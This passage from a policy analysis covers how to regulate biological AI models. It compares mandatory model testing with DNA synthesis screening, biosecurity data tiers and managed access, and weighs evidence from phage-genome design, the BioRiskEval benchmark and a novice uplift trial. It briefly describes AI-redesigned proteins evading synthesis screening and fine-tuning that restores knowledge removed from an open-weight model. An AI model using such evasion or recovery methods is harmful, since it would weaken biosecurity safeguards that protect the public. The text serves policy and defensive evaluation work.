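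GovAI sketches how to combine the results into "safeguard levels" that take the adversary into account. A deployment might have adequate protection against one kind of attacker but not against a more capable one. Specifying the attacker is more useful than calling a model "safe", because people can ask whether that attacker is the one they should worry about. GovAI presents the levels as preliminary. Current tests mostly examine the model's own safeguards, and evaluators still need ways to assess access controls and monitoring after release.

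*BioTIER* (2026), published a month after GovAI's report, is a benchmark of whether models refuse risky biological requests. A shared test of this kind could supply part of the evidence. But GovAI's report hasn't had formal peer review, and it addresses frontier AI models. It would need substantial changes to cover an open-weight protein model, which can't refuse a request and has no accounts to monitor. CSIS notes that only a handful of biological design tools have any safeguards, such as the Evo models' data exclusions. A version of the standard might test how much work it would take to restore the missing knowledge in those few, but the other tools would have no safeguard to test.

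### Three bills on measurement and data

On 15 September 2026, six days after it called for mandatory safety rules, OpenAI endorsed three bills in Congress, none of which would require anyone to test an AI model. Reuters' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* reports the company's view that the bills would help prevent AI models from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses.

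| Bill | Main purpose | Progress | Duty to test AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE Biology Act | Research at NIST on measurement in biotechnology | House committee approved it in July 2026 | None |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | NIST standards for biological data used to train AI | Introduced in both chambers in March 2026 | None |
| Web of Biological Data Act | A single portal for biological data, with access controls | Introduced in both chambers in June 2026 | None |

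The SCALE Biology Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Standards and Calibration for American Leadership in Engineering Biology Act*, 2026) comes closest. It would authorise $348 million over five years for a NIST programme in biometrology, the science of measurement applied to biology. Part of the programme would develop standards and methods that "can inform and address biorisk, biosafety, and biosecurity concerns". NIST would also identify where standardised assessments are needed to manage the risks of new biotechnology. It could perhaps use that authority to study tests of biological AI models, but the bill's description of the programme does not mention AI.

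The programme might help testers indirectly by supporting research on how cells turn the information in DNA into biological functions. That research could make it easier to judge a model's design from its sequence, although the same knowledge could help people design better sequences.

Representative April McClain Delaney introduced the bill in May 2026 with support from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it in July, along with a bill to strengthen American involvement in international AI standards.

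The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) would require NIST to help establish, within two years of enactment, standards for making biological datasets from certain federally funded research suitable for training AI. NIST would test these data standards, not AI models, on a sample of datasets to see whether the standards were clear and whether they burdened researchers too much. The Senate version would also have funding agencies enforce the standards as grant conditions, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*. In early September, the tracker still listed the Senate version as only introduced.

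The third bill, the U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026*, would have the Department of Energy pay a national laboratory to build a single portal for biological data, especially federally funded data. It would authorise $500 million over five years. An outside body would regularly assess the portal's cybersecurity, and more sensitive data would have stricter access controls. Those controls might keep some dangerous data away from people who would misuse it. But the bill's main purpose is to help researchers find and use data, so it would probably also make biological AI models more capable. AIP's FYI's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), which tracks the House version, records no step beyond its introduction as of August.

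OpenAI's endorsement therefore shows support for biological measurement and data. This is easy for the company to support because the bills would impose no new safety duty on it, and better public data could help it build more useful products. Reuters reports that OpenAI also backs a provision of a fourth bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators. Unlike the other bills, that provision would impose a duty related to testing.

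### When "first" becomes "never"

The danger of waiting for standards is that nobody is required to finish them. NIST closed its request for information on chemical and biological models in December 2024. It has since published two drafts on testing, AI 800-1 in January 2025 and guidance on automated tests a year later, but both mainly concern language models and other general-purpose systems. Chan and colleagues observe that international committees trying to write guidelines against the misuse of biotechnology have struggled with inadequate funding, weak enforcement and the speed of AI development.

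There is also no agreed point at which a test becomes good enough. Models will keep changing, so a developer that opposes regulation can always find a reason to wait for another revision, and it may have employees on the committee that decides. Meanwhile, more developers can release open weights. Even a finished standard would only make failures clearer, without obliging a company to act on them. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, contrasts AI with other industries, where a company whose main product failed key safety tests would recall it or delay the next version.

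Supporters can answer that Congress should set a date for the standard to become legally binding. A statute might give NIST two years to publish a method for testing the most worrying biological models. Developers would have to use the method from the third year, and a regulator would set limits a year later, once it had seen some results. NIST would keep revising the method, so the statute wouldn't freeze it.

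The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act already has this structure, though only for data. It sets a two-year deadline for the standards, orders changes to federal purchasing rules to implement them, requires annual reviews and ends the scheme after ten years. Congress could write similar provisions for model testing. But a bad safety test might let a dangerous model through, which is more serious than the wasted research time a bad data format causes.

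A date may not be enough, since the EU set dates for its rules on high-risk AI and postponed them when the standards were late. The statute would have to specify what happens if NIST misses its deadline. If the duty were postponed until the standards were ready, developers who preferred no law would benefit from every delay. Starting on schedule with whatever draft was available would give them a reason to help finish the work, but the law might then impose the kind of unreliable test that waiting for standards was meant to avoid.

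A duty to report would be a safer fallback. If the standard was late, developers would have to tell the government which tests they had run, how, and what they had found, but their models wouldn't have to meet any limit. The revoked executive order had a similar interim rule, and STREAM shows what a report on benchmark results could contain. The law would also have to require developers that had run no tests to explain why, to avoid the order's main weakness. NIST could use the evidence from many models to improve its method. The reports wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model in the meantime, so this compromise is easier to accept for people who think today's biological models pose little risk than for people who expect a dangerous one within the next two years.

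## The case for putting legal duties on DNA synthesis, data and access instead

A law could reduce the danger from biological AI models without requiring anyone to test one. A person who designs a virus on a computer still has to turn the design into physical DNA or RNA, which laboratories commonly order from specialist companies. Congress could require those companies to check what they sell and who buys it. It could also restrict the data a model would use to learn about dangerous viruses, or limit who can use the most capable models.

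The argument starts from the view, common among protein designers, that a design is not a hazard until somebody makes it. Its second premise is that governments can realistically regulate synthesis companies but not models. The companies are fairly few, and they have addresses, customers and a physical product to deliver. Anyone can copy a model file, and no regulator could now find every copy of Evo 2. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls synthesis providers one of the few "chokepoints" between biological know-how on a computer and the ability to use it.

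Checking orders also covers cases that model testing would miss, such as a design from an untested model or a dangerous sequence copied from a scientific paper without AI. A DNA company has more information than a model tester, because it has a specific order from a named customer and can ask what the order is for. Its mistakes are also easier to correct than those of a regulator that wrongly passes an open-weight model, whose release can't be reversed. A false alarm delays one order, and a company that finds a flaw in its screening software can fix it for later orders.

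The White House took a similar approach in its July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy applies when researchers plan to make a dangerous agent that resulted from computational research. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including developing models, unless an entity of concern, such as a country of concern, is involved.

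### How synthesis screening works

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence as text. Software compares it with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins to find what US policy calls sequences of concern. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 federal framework counted a sequence as one if its best match was a sequence from an agent on a federal control list and no unregulated organism had an identical sequence. Without the second condition, companies would hold up many harmless orders, because related organisms share many of their genes.

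The company also checks the customer. Someone who orders part of a dangerous virus may well be developing a vaccine, so the company investigates a match before deciding whether to fill, delay or refuse the order.

Customer checks are less developed than sequence checks. Edward You represented the FBI when the US government wrote its first guidance. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that the group had more expertise in sequences and "did much less" to understand customers' intentions. He would now invite people who understand logistics and the relationship between customers and vendors.

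Some laboratories make DNA on the premises with machines called benchtop synthesisers. No outside company sees what these machines make, so the manufacturer has to build the sequence check into the machine and screen buyers.

### From industry practice to a funding condition

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. The experiment showed that gene synthesis could be used for harm as well as good. Private organisations took the first steps against misuse, and by the mid-2000s they had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, but it applied only to companies that chose to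 join.

Government guidance followed in November 2009, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, a proposal meant to reduce the risk that people "with ill intent" would exploit commercial synthesis. The final version, released in 2010, was voluntary. In October 2023 HHS issued broader guidance, also voluntary, titled *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, with baseline standards for the industry and advice for everyone else involved. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from HHS's preparedness office (ASPR), explains that the 2023 guidance recommends that both suppliers and customers verify anyone who receives a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer. It also recommends that manufacturers of benchtop synthesis machines screen sequences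 and buyers.

ISO 20688-2, an international standard published in 2024, covers the production and quality control of synthetic genes, and its requirements include biosecurity screening. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends that US rules align with ISO standards, which would make it easier for a foreign supplier to satisfy several governments with one system.

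Concern about AI prompted the first screening condition tied to federal funding. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which also created the reporting rule for biological models, told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), released that April, only encouraged suppliers to screen. But scientists who took federal money for life-science research would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, so a supplier that declined would lose those customers.

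The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* told researchers that they would probably have to check their suppliers from 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the screening framework. The replacement arrived 15 months late, and in the meantime companies had trouble knowing what to prepare for. On 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter standard was due to take effect in 11 days and that the promised guidance on applying it had not appeared.

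The new policy came out on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much stronger system. Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

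Under the 2024 framework, suppliers attested to their own compliance. Under the new policy, NIST will red-team both the screening software and the suppliers. Violators can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against her whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

This system has most of what a mandate needs, including a test, an authority and penalties. But it binds only people who take federal research money and the suppliers that want their business, so a company that serves only private customers can ignore it.

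### S. 3741 and the open letter

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026 to extend the duty to suppliers generally. According to Mondaq, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, and order a review of existing federal powers and a plan to fill the gaps. Companies would also have to keep records for use in later investigations, according to SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*.

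The advocacy group ARI (2026) notes that an earlier bill, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, had first proposed mandatory standards, and that five Republican and five Democratic members of Congress had urged the White House to impose them. The European Commission had also included gene synthesis screening in a proposed biotechnology law.

In an open letter dated 3 June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the signatories asked Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory in the United States that session. They argued that records would do some good even before an investigation, since "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse". FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from one of the letter's organisers, lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with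 Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA synthesis companies.

The DNA companies' support is fairly strong evidence that the duty is workable, because they would have to carry it out. They also have a commercial reason to want it. The preamble to the November policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip the safeguards, and a law would put the same cost on both. The AI executives' signatures are weaker evidence because, as ChinaTalk points out, screening costs AI developers little and most of the burden falls on synthesis companies. Signing also didn't mean that they rejected model testing, since OpenAI and Anthropic each published plans for compulsory evaluation of frontier models in the same month.

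By mid-November Congress had passed neither S. 3741 nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and aims for a law early in the next Congress. Under NTI's proposal, Commerce would issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years, while NIST would test the screening software. Until then the whole system depends on an executive policy, which a later president could revoke.

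### What screening misses

The most obvious gap is suppliers that don't screen. The funder Sentinel Bio has set two targets for 2030, described in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-team tests.

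Suppose 80% of suppliers screened orders, and those that did caught a dangerous order nine times in ten. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. One who knew which suppliers didn't screen would have much better odds, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A certification scheme makes that hard, because grant holders have to be able to find out which suppliers are certified. A law that covered every supplier would remove this problem inside the United States.

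A US screening requirement would not solve the problem in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and suggests putting screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI. Hopkins is more hopeful about commercial pressure, arguing that many foreign companies may adopt screening without a treaty if they have to screen in order to sell to Americans. That would give a company a reason to screen its American orders, but not necessarily its other orders.

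王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays experts' comments to *Science* on the November policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that it would make misuse harder but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money for so much work in so little time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) calls DNA synthesis and export controls the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch,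 but says that governments lack the capacity to enforce them as the technical barriers fall.

AI can also make screening less effective, because screening software has mostly looked for resemblance to known threats and a biological model can produce proteins that differ a lot from anything in nature. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2025, some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past the screening software in computer tests. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared, and that the researchers had not shown that the designs would be dangerous.

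Both sides can use this result. Supporters of screening can point out that screening companies repaired the fault before the public heard of it. But the companies repaired it because a well-equipped team had looked for it. Later models may produce designs that the repaired software misses, so somebody has to keep testing it and pay for the work.

The stricter standard that Ram describes would have required suppliers to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a list. This is the right aim, but screening companies would need software to predict the function of new proteins, and the best software for that may well be another biological AI model. Someone would then have to test how accurate its predictions were.

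Screening for known threats is much easier to measure. A tester can send a supplier a listed sequence, which the supplier should flag, and see whether it does. So NIST could enforce that part of a screening law now, while it works out how to test the response to AI-designed sequences. NTI also wants Congress to authorise that testing.

### Restricting the most sensitive data

A second control would apply before anyone trains a model. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose restricting a small part of the data that scientists produce about viruses. They reason that computing power and code are widely available, but new laboratory data on viruses takes money and expertise to produce. Developers have found that a model does worse on viruses when they leave virus data out of its training. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls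 at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on early precautions for genetic engineering.

The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model might learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most of biology | Anyone |
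| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Approved users, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities and hardware security keys |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use, in a secure computing environment |
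| BDL-4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who pass advance screening, in a secure environment with the closest monitoring |

The secure environments for the top two levels already have counterparts in medicine, such as OpenSAFELY in England, where researchers analyse health records without taking copies away. A scientist sends her code to the data, the code runs on isolated computers, and only results that pass a check can leave. The environment would also keep in the raw weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data. Nobody has yet used such a system for very large training runs, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to be expensive. They want Congress to fund a platform that small laboratories could use.

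An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for both private and federally funded laboratories. Before collecting data, the lead scientist would classify it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would review her decision by a guaranteed deadline, and she could appeal. The Board would handle the most worrying experiments. To avoid slowing the response to an epidemic, the rules would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak at the time.

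The proposal would place no burden on most biologists, and it might even help people who want open models. If the dangerous data were hard to get, developers could worry less about what others might add to a model after its release. But the proposal covers only new data, so virus sequences that are already public would stay public, and anyone could keep training models on them. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, because a dataset that one country publishes is available to all.

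Bloomfield and colleagues base the tiers on the assumption that a model needs data on what a virus does, as well as its sequence, to become good at the most dangerous tasks. That assumption may be wrong. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If larger models can learn enough from ordinary sequences, the top tiers would protect data that an attacker no longer needed. To test the assumption, researchers would have to train models with and without particular kinds of data and compare what they could do. This is a form of model testing, but its purpose is to classify data rather than to decide whether a developer may release a particular model.

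### Managing who can use a model

The remaining control, managed access, applies to finished models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper from NTI, proposes matching the checks on a model's users to the model's level of risk. It draws on six case studies, 15 further interviews and a workshop. The framework allows lighter checks on people who use a model through a hosted interface than on those who receive the full model, including its code, data and weights, because the host keeps control of a hosted model.

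| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
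| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and new experimental data about them | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A user would show that she is identifiable and legitimate by confirming an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If she also needed a reason for access, the developer or host would check her identity more carefully, by a call or an official document, and look for publications or other signs that she works in science. For a specific project, it would examine her plans and funding, and might contact a colleague who knew about the work. DNA companies often go further for high-risk orders and ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval.

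Researchers on Microsoft's screening study judged that some of the resulting data and tools could help people get past screening, so they arranged tiered access to them with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation. Commercial developers also offer different users different versions of a model, though often to protect their business as much as the public.

The checks are familiar and mostly cheap at level 2, but someone has to keep doing them for years, and an academic group may lose the person who ran the system when her contract ends. Checks of "legitimacy" also tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello suggest flexible criteria and shared platforms that would verify users for many developers. A hosted model can even widen access, because scientists can use it without powerful computers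 or programming skill. However, one of their interviewees warned that some scientists might not want to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would cost them funding.

The framework is voluntary, though it suggests that governments and funders create incentives to adopt it once people have more experience using it. It would not affect models that are already public, and many journals and funders require scientists to share models openly. A legislature could require developers or hosting platforms to follow the framework, but would first need a reliable way to assign the risk levels.

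### Whether these controls can replace model testing

Carter and Butchello say that best practices for rating these tools "are not established". They point developers to a list of misuse scenarios and to factors that raise a model's level, such as new experimental data or laboratory-tested designs. This leaves room for disagreement over the level of models such as Evo 2 and ESM3. Both resemble the broad model in the level 2 example but have produced designs that worked in the laboratory, which counts towards a higher level. A developer who chose level 2 would check only that users were identifiable and legitimate before handing over the weights, while one who chose level 3 would also ask for a reason. Neither could show that the other was wrong without some test of what the models can do.

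Managed access therefore depends on model evaluation even more than the data tiers do. If a developer wrongly puts a model at level 1, anyone can download it before the mistake is discovered.

A government laboratory could evaluate a sample of models and datasets and publish its findings as a simple classification, so the law might not need to require every developer to test. A university group would look up its model's level, much as it looks up the rules for a chemical, instead of running its own red-team exercise. This would cost far less than testing each model and would produce fewer dangerous results for people to keep secret. Its weakness is that an unusual model might not fit any of the categories, and unusual models are the most likely to have surprising capabilities.

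Testing in turn depends on access controls, because finding a dangerous model achieves little unless someone can then limit access to it. The 2024 proposal for compulsory evaluation relied on hosted access for that purpose. Bloomfield and Pannu helped write both that proposal and the data proposal, so they evidently see data controls as compatible with testing.

The case for synthesis screening alone is stronger. Screening would stop some attacks even if biological AI made no further progress, and it doesn't require anyone to rate a model. Its supporters can fairly argue that a government with limited money should fix it first. But Rivera's objection still applies. Screening is close to the last check before a dangerous design becomes a physical object, and if it fails there may be little time to find out. How much a government should spend on an earlier check depends on how soon biological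 models can produce harmful designs that screeners don't recognise, which can't be determined without testing the models.

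## Whether tests of biological models are good enough to enforce

A regulator who blocks the release of a model has to defend that decision, perhaps in court, against a developer who knows the model better than the regulator does. A test that supports such a decision must meet four conditions. It must be valid, meaning its result predicts the harm legislators want to prevent and not only skill at the test. It must be repeatable, so that two competent laboratories would reach the same verdict on the same model. It must be safe to run, which rules out making a dangerous organism to prove that a model can design one. And it must lead to a predictable decision, even when the result is uncertain.

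Researchers can learn a lot from a test that doesn't meet one of these conditions, but the conditions matter when someone could lose the right to publish a model because of a bad result.

### What the phage genomes show

The strongest published evidence of what a genome model can do comes from King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. They used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete phage genomes, using the phage ΦX174 as a template. Its genome was the first DNA genome to be sequenced, in 1977. Brian Hie, whose laboratory did the work, explains in Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* that biologists know ΦX174 so well that the team could see how new each design was.

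The models generated about 300 candidate genomes, and 16 of them produced viruses that could infect the bacterium *E. coli*. Some killed it faster than ΦX174 does. The Decoder reports that the team made 302 designs as DNA, while other accounts give 285 as the number tested. The success rate is 5.3% with the first count and 5.6% with the second. The difference doesn't matter here, but it could if a result fell near a legal limit, so a standard would have to specify, for instance, whether a design that nobody manages to build counts as a failure.

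The experiment was safe because a phage needs a bacterium's machinery to copy itself and can't use a human cell's. Scientific American still warned that the work "may pose immense danger to human health". The worry is mostly about what others might do next, and *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* mentions concern that someone could apply a similar approach to small viruses with pandemic potential.

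The result is hard to dispute as evidence about phages, since the viruses either grew or didn't, but a regulator can infer much less from it about human viruses. The researchers gave the models extra training on phage genomes and a well-known phage to imitate, while Evo 2's developers had left human viruses out of its training data. The harmless substitute was therefore the kind of virus the model was best trained on, so success with it probably overstates what the released model could do with a human pathogen.

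The evidence is mixed on how novel AI-designed phages are. King and colleagues confirmed that one of their phages packages its DNA with a protein only distantly related to the usual one. But Chan and colleagues cite work by Black and others in which Evo 2's viable phage genomes stayed close to known sequences. Chan and colleagues are not entirely reassured by this, because a close relative of a known virus can still be dangerous.

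The success rate also depends on the team running the test. A team that filtered its designs more carefully on a computer before building them would get a higher rate from the same model, so two laboratories could report different rates without either making a mistake.

A working genome is also not enough to make a harmful agent. *From prompts to genomes* argues that a model can write a plausible sequence that wouldn't work as an organism, because a genome has to coordinate its own copying and regulation, and a virus has to package its genome and be compatible with its host. To cause a large outbreak, a virus would probably also need to reproduce well in people, spread between them, make them seriously ill and withstand immunity or treatment. Someone would also have to obtain the DNA and do the laboratory work.

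In a hypothetical example, an attacker must complete three steps and has a 10% chance of success at each, so the overall chance is 1 in 1,000. A model that raised the chance at the design step to 60% would raise the overall chance to 6 in 1,000. A test of the design step alone would correctly show a sixfold gain, but the attacker would still almost certainly fail. Legislators would have to decide whether their limit applies to the gain or to the final chance, because experiments can't settle that question.

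The best-known red-team exercise for protein models is Microsoft's study of DNA screening. The study used computer tests to expose a weakness in that safeguard, but it didn't show that any of the designs would cause harm.

### As released or as modified

Evo 2's developers relied on leaving dangerous data out of its training, and a tester can check how well that works without making anything. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests for this purpose. Some of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which based its warning about filtered models on this work.

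BioRiskEval uses three tests to measure what a model can predict about viruses. The sequence modelling test measures how well the model predicts the genomes of viruses that infect people, using a score called perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. The mutational effect prediction test compares the model's scores for about 156,000 mutations with published laboratory measurements of their effects. The virulence prediction test compares estimates drawn from the model with 369 published records of how lethal strains of influenza were to mice.

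Wei and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 with ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses, and with a Llama language model not trained on DNA sequences. The Llama model served as a control, because if it had done as well as Evo 2, the scores would have reflected something other than biological knowledge. Evo 2 did clearly better than the Llama model.

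They found that excluding the data limited some abilities more than others, and that a determined user could recover part of what was missing.

Evo 2's best predictions about mutations matched the laboratory measurements only modestly, and Wei and colleagues write that people couldn't readily exploit them for harm, so the findings aren't evidence that the model is dangerous. They tested only one model with excluded data, had virulence records for only one kind of virus, and didn't examine whether a model could design viral proteins or change which hosts a virus infects.

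BioRiskEval does well on two of the four conditions. It is safe, because it uses data that was already public and runs entirely on a computer. It should also be repeatable, since another laboratory can run the same calculation on the same weights. Its validity is less certain. Wei and colleagues doubt that perplexity can stand in for knowledge of virulence, because a large improvement in sequence modelling brought almost no improvement in virulence prediction. A law that required only the perplexity test, the least expensive of the three, could easily miss the ability that worried legislators. Nobody has decided what score on any of the tests should stop a release.

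The study's main lesson for a rule is that it should specify which version of a model to test. Arc Institute's reassuring red-team result describes Evo 2 as released, while Wei and colleagues' result describes what it could become if someone modified it. If a law simply told developers to "test the model", they could comply by testing only the released version.

Testing the released version may be enough for a model that stays on its developer's computers. A rule for open-weight models should also cover modified copies, but it would need to limit how much modification it covers. A skilled team with enough data and computing power could teach almost any large model about viruses, so without a limit the test would measure the team's effort more than the model.

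One solution is to give every tester the same budget. A standard might, for example, allow two weeks, $10,000 of computing and only public data. The result would then show roughly how far an attacker with those resources could get. Wei and colleagues point to a similar idea for language models, in which testers estimate the most a model could gain from malicious retraining. A fixed budget would make results comparable, though someone would have to adjust it as computing got cheaper.

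Choosing a baseline is harder. Evo 2, with its ability partly restored, predicted mutations about as well as ESM 2, which is already public. Blocking a modified model prevents little if it only matches what an attacker can already download. But if regulators always compare a new model with the best public one, each release makes the next easier to justify, and the risk can grow in steps that each look small. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a set date, would avoid this. Developers would fairly object that it penalizes them for abilities that others had already released.

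Testing modified copies is also less safe than testing the original. If the modification succeeds, the tester has a model more dangerous than the one the developer planned to publish. The tester would need to secure that copy, delete it afterwards and keep the method confidential, which would be hard for a small university group.

### A limit of twofold uplift

An uplift study comes closer to what legislators care about than a test of the model alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised laboratory trial of 153 people that Chan and colleagues reviewed. The trial tested chatbots, not biological AI models, but it shows how a legal limit would work with about the best published evidence of this kind.

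The participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, and worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless substitute virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

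The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 chatbot users (5.2%) and five of the 76 others (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

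If a law banned the release of any model that at least doubled novices' success, the regulator's decision on these chatbots would depend on how it handled the uncertainty.

| Rule | Figure to compare with the limit of 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | The estimate, 1.42 | Passes |
| Guarded acceptance | The top of the interval, 2.62 | Not shown to be below the limit |
| Guarded rejection | The bottom of the interval, 0.74 | Not shown to be above the limit |

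The interval runs from slightly worse performance by novices to performance more than twice as good, and it includes no effect. The chatbots therefore neither pass nor fail, unless the law ignores this uncertainty.

The regulator could instead ask how likely the true figure is to exceed the limit. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the typical uplift is above twofold. With the same evidence, the chatbots would pass under a law that tolerated a 20% chance but fail under one that tolerated 5%.

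The law would also have to specify which estimate counts. The developer could cite 0.79, which comes from the measure the researchers had registered in advance, and argue that its chatbot seemed to make novices slightly worse. The regulator could cite 1.42, which uses more of the data but comes from an analysis the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished. The result can also depend on which participants are included. On the cell culture task, the chatbot group's advantage was just short of statistical significance among everyone who started, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

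A much larger trial would help. If 6.6% of people succeed without a chatbot and the true ratio is about 1.4, then by a standard calculation each group would need more than 700 people for the top of the interval to typically fall to 2. That is nearly ten times as many people in total as took part, and each would need eight weeks of laboratory time. Few universities could pay for that, and the chatbots might be obsolete before the results came out.

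Easier tasks would produce more successes and so narrower intervals, but a limit expressed as a ratio can stop making sense on them. On the cell culture task, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Double that rate is more than 100%, so no chatbot could break a law that prohibited doubling it. A limit in percentage points would avoid this problem, but a model that raised success from 1% to 4% on something very dangerous would count as adding only three points.

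The right difficulty is also hard to choose in advance. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish the core sequence. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of estimates were far too high, and the trial ended up with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *BioTIER* also attributes the trial's weak statistical power to the high failure rate in both groups. A regulator relying on expert advice to design the trial would probably have had the same problem.

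Even so, the trial was one of the most careful in the field, and it produced useful evidence that a pass mark would leave out. Chatbot users were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, so the chatbots may have helped people more with getting started than with finishing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to watch than to read about.

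Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would be hard for a real attacker. But they had only four hours of training in how to use chatbots, and the chatbots are now more than a year old. The trial also ran at a single site, so it can't show how much the result would vary between laboratories.

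### Newer trials measure different things

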